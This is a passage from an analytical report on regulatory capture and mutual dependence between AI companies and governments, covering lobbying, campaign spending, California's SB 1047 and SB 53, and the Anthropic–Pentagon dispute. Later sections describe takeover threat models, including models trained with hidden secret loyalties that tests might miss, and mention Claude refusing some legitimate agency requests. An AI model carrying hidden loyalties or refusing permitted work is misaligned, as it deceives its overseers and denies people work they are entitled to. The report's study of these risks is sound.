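Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic who alleges capture has to show harm to the public, an attempt by companies to influence the policy, and a causal link between the two. Evidence of attempts is plentiful because lobbying reports, campaign finance filings and job changes are often public. The causal link is usually the hardest to prove. A legislator who weakens a bill after meeting a company may have heard the same objection from a university, or may already have wanted a weaker bill.

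### Interviews, news reports and public comments

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, most of them in the United States. Experts described agenda-setting (steering the problems and solutions that policymakers discuss) as an important form of influence in 15 interviews, and advocacy, such as private meetings with legislators, in 13. Some worried that companies set the agenda by publishing their own safety policies, which legislators may then treat as the starting point for a law.

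Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Their answers are better evidence of how companies seek influence than of how much they gain. The researchers showed them a list of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers, and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might have disagreed about which policies counted as captured.

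Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, and two researchers read each article and noted which mechanisms it described. They found 249 instances, and 89 articles described at least one.

That total depends heavily on what the researchers counted. Their list of mechanisms includes lobbying and bribery, but also "hyping technologies", "playing victim" and disregarding existing laws. A company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily influenced a policymaker. The two readers of each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They resolved their disagreements through discussion, but other readers might have reached different results.

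The choice of articles also affected the results. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared because the articles concerned capture, and the other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. Birhane and colleagues describe capture as an emergency but do not claim that the mechanisms they found changed any regulation.

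The third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined public comments that companies and others submitted on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies. The researchers removed short comments and mass-produced duplicates, which left 2,664. They used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

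Comments from businesses cited fewer sources than those from any other group except individuals. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. This weighs against the explanation that companies were winning through superior information, because their comments might then be expected to contain more evidence than other people's.

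Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. Their method is not well suited to detecting the kind that Wagner described, in which companies overwhelm an agency with material. They compared comments of equal length, which removes the effect of volume, and excluded the reports that commenters attached. They also counted trade associations separately, although the associations often speak for the same businesses and cited legal sources more than three times as often. Counting citations also misses a company's own test data, which might persuade an agency more than a long bibliography.

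The study also could not measure whether the comments changed anything, because many of the 40 proceedings had not produced a rule. It cites research by Alexander Love on 854 other federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may therefore discuss a company's comment at length and still reject it.

### What companies spend on lobbying

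Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, and spending kept rising in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to official disclosures cited in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Earlier in the year, six AI and technology companies employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026).

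Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter and OpenAI $1.2 million, both records, according to CNBC figures reported by Quartz (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues. OpenAI's lobbyists concentrated more on copyright, energy and data centres. These sums do not show what the companies wanted, since a company may also be lobbying for a stricter rule.

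Rising lobbying spending can be a sign that regulators are getting tougher. Companies have more reason to lobby when officials threaten their business, as the Commerce Department did in June when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI by October, according to a count that POGO cites. Lobbying would be better evidence of capture if researchers could match a company's request to a change in one of those bills, but federal disclosures name only the general issues and bills lobbyists discussed, not the wording they asked for.

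### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

AI companies and their investors also funded two opposing campaigns in the congressional elections of November 2026. Both worked mainly through super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supported lighter regulation, and its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It claimed that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, although the super PAC's own filing showed $50.3 million, according to NOTUS. Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety, was on the other side. It received $20 million from Anthropic and has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

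Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's political donations at more than $180 million by late September. The centre, which campaigns for limits on such spending, presents the donations as an effort to drown out the public. But the donors it names, who include Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders, did not all support the same policy. According to Fortune (2026), groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million by late June, while groups that favoured lighter rules had spent $22 million.

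Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state legislature, ran for Congress in Manhattan, and Leading the Future had made him its first target. Fortune described the race as the only one up to that point in which the two campaigns had fought over the same seat. It wrote that AI companies were "getting very little in return" across the 35 elections it counted.

Leading the Future had some early success. In the spring, after a string of primary wins, it pledged $1.5 million to three more Republicans in safe districts, according to Fox News. In such districts the primary normally decides who goes to Congress, so a modest sum can matter. But a group can also improve its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found this pattern at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Its candidates won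 all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

In November, the AI industry's money mostly failed to win the races where it might have made a difference. AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed were defeated (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Crypto and AI groups spent $74.7 million backing the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Much of that was crypto money, including most of the spending against Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio. The two industries spent $250 million in total, of which $170 million came from crypto, leaving about $80 million from AI.

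These defeats are evidence against the idea that AI companies can buy a friendly Congress. They don't prove that the money backfired, because Democrats won control of Congress and many Republicans would have lost even without AI groups' support. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of the Democratic victories to anger over data centres, which super PACs could not easily reduce with advertising.

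Spending can also influence legislators who never face an attack. A senator who has watched a $10 million campaign target a colleague may quietly drop a bill, and nobody would record the decision as a result of the money. White argues that crypto groups draw much of their influence from fear of such attacks, and that their losses have reduced it. To test the argument for AI, researchers would need to compare how legislators voted before and after a group threatened them.

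### People who changed sides

Several well-documented cases of the revolving door between government and AI companies provide evidence of capture. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in the AI company Mistral and advised it. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed independently raised his case because he then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from requirements in the EU AI Act.

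In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving developers of foundation models to codes of conduct, which would have suited the French company Mistral. The final EU AI Act imposed binding duties anyway, but exempted developers of most open models from some paperwork. This helped Mistral, which published open models. France also had its own reasons to protect a national champion, and other supporters of open software wanted the same exemption.

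Rishi Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute as British prime minister in 2023 and became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. The official committee that reviewed the appointments saw a risk that the companies would appear to gain unfair access to government. It told him not to lobby ministers or officials for two years after leaving office. Sunak said he would give his pay to charity. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the equivalent American institute, also joined Anthropic in 2025, a few months after her institute signed a testing agreement with the company.

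People have also moved from AI companies into government. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had been an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before he led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Birhane and colleagues found ten revolving-door cases in news articles, four of which involved officials who held a stake in a company while in office. A stake creates a clearer conflict of interest than a former job, because the official can profit from their own decisions.

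None of these moves proves that an official favoured a company. Governments need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people have worked for a developer. Banning such moves would leave testing bodies even more dependent on what companies tell them.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that those patents tended to be of lower quality. Patent offices make thousands of similar decisions, so the two economists could compare how the same examiner treated different firms. AI testing bodies have made far fewer decisions and publish little about them, so nobody has been able to run a comparable test.

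### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

Comparing successive versions of a rule allows a closer look at cause and effect. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, the governor vetoed it, and a year later he signed the milder SB 53.

| | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | A developer may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A developer must publish and follow its own safety framework |
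| Shutdown | A developer must be able to shut down a model fully | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model | $1 million |

Companies changed SB 1047 before it passed. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, asking him to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to limit the state's power to punish poor safety practices that had not yet caused harm. In August an Assembly committee made versions of both changes, and Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals.

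This case has a written request, a matching amendment and an acknowledgement from the legislator, which is about as clear as evidence of corporate influence gets. Whether the amendments harmed the public is a separate question. Anthropic argued that a new agency might lock in detailed rules before anyone knew which precautions worked. But if the main danger is a catastrophe, a penalty imposed only after the harm may be too late. People can therefore agree on all the facts of the case and still disagree about whether it was capture.

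The veto is harder to explain. Governor Gavin Newsom rejected the bill, as OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted. But its opponents also included Nancy Pelosi, several other Democrats in Congress and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared that it would damage open models and academic research. Anthropic had by then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored how people used them. Compute thresholds have since proved weak, which makes his objection look stronger than it did then, although it was as much a reason to widen the bill as to reject it.

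Newsom then asked a group of academics, co-led by Li, for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 follows it closely. The milder approach therefore came partly from independent experts. But Li had co-founded an AI start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, one of SB 1047's fiercest opponents. Experts in ten of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues worried about academic capture, in which companies influence policy through the researchers they fund or promote. Still, Li's doubts about strict rules may simply have been her honest view.

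Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. A July 2025 draft required independent audits from 2030, but the final version did not. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state law if they had signed a federal testing agreement or the EU's code of practice. It got a much narrower concession, which lets companies report incidents under a federal standard if the state approves one. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

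Wiener had good reason to compromise regardless of what the companies asked for, because he needed the signature of Governor Newsom, who had vetoed his last attempt. If a bill with audits would have failed, dropping them gave California a weaker law instead of none. But if Newsom would have signed a bill with audits, dropping them benefited the companies that opposed them at the public's expense. Illinois passed a law with yearly audits in 2026, so such a requirement was politically possible in at least one other state.

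### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can show more easily that it complies. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from about 1,000 participants. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed in July 2025.

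Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts diluted the code until protections for human rights became optional. That description fits the change to large-scale illegal discrimination well. The December draft included it among the risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess, but the March draft moved it to a list of risks they might consider. The final code requires developers to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to consider whether a model creates other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so "optional" describes the March draft better than the final code.

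Companies pushed for a lighter code. In February 2025, Meta's head of global affairs called the emerging requirements unworkable, and Google also criticised them. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers had been given their own workshops with the experts who wrote the code, while civil society groups had less access. Industry already accounted for 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials registered in 2023, according to one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed.

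The Act's definition of systemic risk offers another possible explanation for the change. It covers risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can discriminate against job applicants or borrowers. The experts could reasonably have concluded that discrimination belonged under the Act's rules for high-risk uses. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, so it didn't require them to take discrimination off the list.

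Companies probably influenced parts of the final code, but they did not control it. The code kept provisions that they disliked. It calls for outside evaluators to test the most powerful models, with some exceptions, and includes a chapter on copyright. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. More than 40 European companies asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years, but the duties for general-purpose models still took effect in August 2025.

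### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

Some critics think instead that capture leads to strict safety rules, because the leading AI companies want them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which he blamed for harming start-ups.

The R Street Institute gives the fullest version of the capture argument, which starts from competition in the AI market. Five or six companies have taken turns at the frontier, about ten more are close behind, and prices for models of a given quality have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. This competition gives leading developers a strong motive to seek protection. They also have the means, because they have already paid to set up lobbying operations and legislators depend on their expertise. The entrepreneurs who would lose most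 have not yet founded their companies, so nobody lobbies for them. Public fear of AI lets incumbents present rules that help them as rules that protect everyone.

This shows that companies had a motive and an opportunity, but not that any of them obtained such a rule. The laws passed so far fit the theory poorly. The main duties in California, New York and Illinois apply only to large developers, and California raised its revenue threshold while the bill was before the legislature. A company that wanted to burden start-ups would have lobbied for a lower threshold. Amodei made this point in reply to Sacks, and said his company had supported the exemption for smaller firms.

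Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak regulation more than rules that keep competitors out. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to limit competition. One expert thought AI developers had no reason to seek such rules because they were not yet making money from their products, but that argument no longer holds. Another argued that legal barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. This argument is still persuasive for frontier developers, but not for the many small companies that adapt existing models cheaply.

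A narrower version of the charge is more plausible. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to bear the same cost. Anthropic published a safety policy two years before SB 53 required one, so the law demanded little new work from it and more from rivals that had done less. But those rivals were mostly other large companies, and if the practice is worth having, making everyone adopt it also benefits the public. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would be capture only if the rule's costs exceeded its benefits or it displaced a better rule.

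The R Street Institute would rather leave much of AI governance to competing private bodies, such as insurers and voluntary standard-setters. It expects lax bodies to lose their credibility and then their customers. But companies can capture private bodies too, much as polluting plants in Gujarat got falsely favourable reports from auditors they chose and paid.

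## How governments and AI companies come to depend on each other

A government can find it hard to regulate a company whose product it needs, even if the company has never lobbied anyone. One side's dependence on the other is how much worse off it would be if it had to use the best substitute. Suppose a tax office uses one developer's AI to check returns. If switching suppliers would take a year and let $5 billion of fraud through, ministers will hesitate to give the developer an order that might make it withdraw. They would have little reason to hesitate if a rival's model could take over in a week.

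A government agency can depend on an AI company without being captured by it. A tax office's dependence on an AI developer would lead to capture only if the developer used it to shift policy and the change harmed the public. A company can also capture an agency that doesn't need it, for instance by promising jobs to officials.

Companies depend on governments too, for contracts, electricity, permits and courts that enforce their property rights. The side that would lose less if the relationship ended usually has more bargaining power.

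### How each side strengthens or weakens the other

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) sorted relations between states and AI companies into four kinds, according to which side acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other. They objected to treating these relations as a simple contest for control.

| Who acts | Actions that strengthen the other side | Actions that weaken the other side |
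|---|---|---|
| The company | Supplying military and surveillance tools; improving public services; adding to economic growth | Moving to avoid rules; keeping technical details secret; making a country's economy rely on it |
| The state | Paying subsidies; funding research; giving priority access to chips and energy | Imposing fines and audits; restricting exports; cutting off electricity or public computing |

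One transaction can belong in several places in Singh and Reuel's framework. When an army buys a developer's AI, the army becomes stronger and the developer richer, and the army may also find the developer harder to replace. The framework doesn't measure the size of these effects, so it can't predict who would win a dispute. Singh and Reuel also acknowledge that they cover only the major powers and often can't tell whether a company means to weaken a state.

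### What companies can withhold

Expertise is the resource governments find hardest to replace. In 2025 the top salary on the main US civil service scale was about $195,000, while Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million over several years. One such package would cost ten times the yearly budget of the US government's AI testing centre. A regulator needs far fewer experts than a developer, and some people will accept lower pay for public work. But if a regulator can't hire enough experts, its officials have to ask the developer to explain its own model.

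Agencies also use AI from the companies they oversee. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of the US government, and both Anthropic and OpenAI charged agencies $1 for the first year. A low price makes it easy for an agency to start relying on a product before the agency has worked out how much it would cost to stop using it.

On 27 February 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, which became an unplanned test of how much they depended on it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees companies that sell shares to the public, and parts of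 the Commerce Department also withdrew access.

Most civilian agencies depended on Claude only slightly, because they still had the staff who had done the work before and other developers offered similar tools. An agency that had let those staff go and given their work to AI agents could not have switched so easily.

Defence contracts create dependence on both sides, though not equally. In July 2025 the military awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That is at most $100 million a year, about 0.2 percent of the annual revenue rate Anthropic reached in May 2026, so the company could afford to lose it. The military, by contrast, had built Claude into classified systems and needed months to remove it.

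Tax revenue gives companies more leverage in small countries than in large ones. Ten companies pay more than half of Ireland's corporation tax. When the European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, the Irish government challenged the order in court to protect its reputation with multinational investors. It lost in 2024. In the United States, corporate income tax raises only about a tenth of federal revenue, and an AI developer that reinvests its income pays little of it. Taxes on people's earnings raise most of the rest, so if AI replaced much of people's work, the government would need to tax the companies that owned the AI.

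Companies can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week over a law that would make it pay publishers. The government then amended the law, and Facebook restored the news. Singh and Reuel point out that a threat alone may be enough to deter strict oversight. A company with AI workers could move its operations faster than one that has to relocate thousands of families, but it could not move its data centres, and export controls might stop it from taking its models abroad.

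AI adds most to a company's leverage in lobbying and legal work, where a small team can now produce what once took hundreds of people. Even without language models, software could flood an agency with comments. New York's attorney general found that in 2017 a campaign funded by American broadband companies sent the communications regulator about 8.5 million fake comments in the names of real people. Language models can make each message different and more convincing. In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to state legislators. Legislators answered emails written by GPT-3, an early language model, only about two percentage points less often than those written by students.

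A developer could also use AI to contest every request for documents with a detailed brief, at little extra cost. The agency's lawyers might need AI to keep up, and the best legal AI might come from the company they were investigating. This is a forecast, since no developer has been shown to do this, and judges can limit filings. But the company's advantage would grow if it used better models internally than it sold to the government.

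### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, is the clearest evidence of how dependence works in practice. The military had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically because it could not see how the military used the model.

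In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data. Its chief executive, Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

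On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in a meeting with Amodei. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and stop the military's partners from working with it. Or he might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies give priority to government orders.

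The two threats rested on opposite claims, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security. A government that cannot get what it wants from a supplier has these two main options. It can exclude the company if a substitute is available, or try to take control of the company if not.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that relied on them up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. This went much further than cancelling a contract, because a firm that sold boots to the army would have had to stop using Claude even for its own accounts.

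Anthropic feared that the full restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. The government's greatest leverage over Anthropic therefore came from its power over other companies.

### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first.

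The government's entire written case was a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. But undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The department also undermined its own case on 4 March, when the official who had written the memorandum told Amodei, after formally designating Anthropic, that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin nevertheless said that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

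On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation, giving more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to one company's finances, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

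The appeals court's worry has some basis even if Anthropic has no remote switch, because training can make a model refuse a task. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. A military could reasonably choose another supplier if a model might refuse requests in combat, but that risk is a poor reason to stop a boot maker from using Claude.

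On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

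### How long the military took to replace Claude

The department planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August. MeriTalk reported that it had completed about two-thirds of the move by June, and Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said it had completed about 90 percent of the classified work by 10 September. *Pentagon and Anthropic clash, Claude removed* (Jeong, 2026) cites a BBC report that the department stopped using Claude by 5 October, and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained the model. The removal took just over seven months.

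The operational effect of the change is harder to establish. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, said on television that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir runs Maven, a military data system that had used Claude, so he had reason to reassure his customer. Michael claimed that some Maven users preferred the replacements. But in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) also quotes an official who reported doing in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed this partly on the government platform, which did not let users build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

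Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The department has since brought in several suppliers. Losing any one of them would now disrupt its work less, so it is less dependent on each without having to build its own model.

Anthropic could manage without the department too. Its annualised revenue kept growing through the summer, and it sold shares to the public in November. This doesn't show that the designation was harmless, because Lin's order had suspended the ban on wider dealings with contractors before it could take full effect.

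Both sides could survive the break because the market was competitive. If Anthropic had been years ahead of every rival, excluding it would have hurt the military far more, and Hegseth might have compelled it to cooperate instead. Compounding capability could therefore both make a company more powerful and make a government more determined to control it.

### China's controls over its companies

China's government can act against a technology company faster and with less resistance from courts. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later, officials stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised about $34 billion, more than any previous share sale.

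In April 2021 China's competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), 4 percent of its 2019 domestic sales. Alibaba said it accepted the penalty "with sincerity". That summer the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York despite official concerns about its data. Within days, regulators opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. Didi left the New York exchange the following year.

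The authorities had real grounds for some of these actions. Alibaba had stopped merchants from selling on rival sites, and Ant arranged huge numbers of loans while keeping little of the risk. But other founders learned from the timing of the action against Ant to avoid public criticism of the authorities as well as bad lending.

State shareholdings with special rights give governments a less visible form of control. A public body buys a stake of about 1 percent in an important subsidiary and receives a board seat and a say over certain decisions, often about content. The stake in ByteDance was of this kind, and a state fund took a similar one in an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. With a director on the board, officials can learn of a plan and object before the company carries it out. An American regulator usually finds out later, unless the company chooses to tell it.

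Even with these tools, China still needed its companies. Alibaba lost more than half its market value between October 2020 and the end of 2021, and the wider campaign discouraged private investment. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Ma and other technology founders to a meeting and encouraged them to expand. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argued in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulation tends to swing from leniency to sudden harshness and back, partly because officials wait for signals from top leaders.

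China's record is good evidence that a determined state can control very large companies, but weaker evidence that the state uses this power for the public's benefit, since nobody outside the government could make it justify its action against Ant. In the US, by contrast, Anthropic obtained a court order against the president's instructions in less than three weeks.

### The argument that a company could overpower its regulator

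Alibaba and Anthropic both needed thousands of employees and had strong rivals. Some writers think AI could remove both limits. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, argues in *Extreme power concentration* that a few people could eventually use AI to make all the important decisions about the future. The argument has five premises when applied to a company and its regulator.

1. AI learns to do AI research as well as people, and each improvement speeds up the next.
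2. One company gains a large lead, which its rivals cannot close in time.
3. The company can turn that lead into money, persuasion, hacking or military strength.
4. It no longer needs many people's cooperation, because AI does their work.
5. The government notices too late, or can no longer act without the company's help.

The recent acceleration at Anthropic somewhat supports the first premise, although a shortage of computing power may slow the process. The evidence for the second premise is much weaker, because leading developers have continued to overtake one another. 80,000 Hours itself mentions that the feedback might die out or that more companies might reach the frontier.

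The third premise covers several routes. A company might become rich enough to bypass existing institutions, or control so much information that voters and officials could not understand what was happening. It might also help someone seize a government directly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worried that this could happen through AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader instead of the law, systems that their makers trained to have secret loyalties, or a small group's exclusive access to the most capable models.

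Their main reason for concern is the fourth premise. A coup has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running, and any of them may refuse. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about large projects such as the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. AI could remove this check on plotters, and on executives who want to falsify safety tests.

In the organisation's fictional scenario, the fifth premise comes true gradually, without anyone having to break the law. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger, but the proposal fails after economic models produced by the leading company's AI predict a collapse.

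An argument with five premises can seem more likely to be true than it is. If each premise had a 60 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 8 percent. That would still be a very high chance of losing democratic government. Some routes to that outcome also need fewer steps. For example, a company with several close rivals could still build a hidden loyalty into a model that it sold to an army.

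### Force, courts, energy and chips

A government can send police or soldiers into the buildings that house a company's computers. No AI developer has an army, and staff who ignored a lawful order could go to prison. A government can also cut off electricity. Singh and Reuel cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the world's data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an amount that would be hard to hide or replace quickly. A company can generate some of its own power, as xAI has done with gas turbines in Memphis, but it still needs fuel and permits.

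Governments can also use chips to control AI developers, because few companies can make the most advanced ones. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, so the United States would need help from its allies to cut off a developer completely. Stopping new supplies would slow the developer's growth, but the chips it already had would keep working, and better software could make them more productive.

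Courts can freeze a company's money, cancel its contracts and put someone else in charge. Apart from physical equipment, nearly everything a company owns is a legal claim that others honour because courts enforce it, so an outlawed company would struggle to spend its revenue.

These powers make an open revolt by a company very unlikely to succeed today. They are less useful against a company that stays within the law while the government comes to rely on it. Soldiers can switch off a data centre, but if hospitals, banks and the tax office all run on it, ministers may not dare to give the order. A company can therefore weaken the state's controls in practice through ordinary sales, because the more institutions depend on its systems, the more harm the government would do by using those controls.

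Control of force is also less secure if the armed forces run on a company's AI. In its case against Anthropic, the department said it feared that the company might secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivery. Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do so, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. But such an alteration would in principle be the secret loyalty that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described, and a company could make it before delivery even if it could not reach the model afterwards. Cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model before the military uses it, but it is uncertain whether such tests could find a well-hidden loyalty.

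### When the government takes over the company

A government strong enough to stop any company could also force one to serve it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include heads of state among the people who might use AI to seize power, and 80,000 Hours warns against military AI trained to obey an official instead of the law. A president who controlled the leading AI developer would have its models as well as the army, and fewer people in the company or the army could refuse an order.

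Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was a step in this direction, although he did not carry it out and no court has decided whether it would have been legal. The limits he wanted Anthropic to drop included one that protected Americans from their own government. A company can therefore restrain the state by refusing its demands, much as an employee can restrain an executive.

Relying on such refusals invites a serious democratic objection. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier of essential military AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. Nobody elected Amodei, and another executive might use the same power to protect profits or a political ally. The objection is weaker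 when the supplier states its limits before signing and the government can buy elsewhere, as it could here.

Competition between suppliers makes a government less dependent on any one company, but it also makes each company's refusal less effective. On the day Trump banned Anthropic's products, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI said the deal included safeguards, but Amodei called them "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. One supplier's limits can protect the public only if the other suppliers insist on them too or Congress writes them into law.

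## How to build a regulator that resists capture and keeps pace

A regulator can fail because it will not act or cannot act in time. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that FINMA had used many of its powers but never the strongest. An honest and determined agency can also fail if it needs three years to write a rule about models that companies replace every few months.

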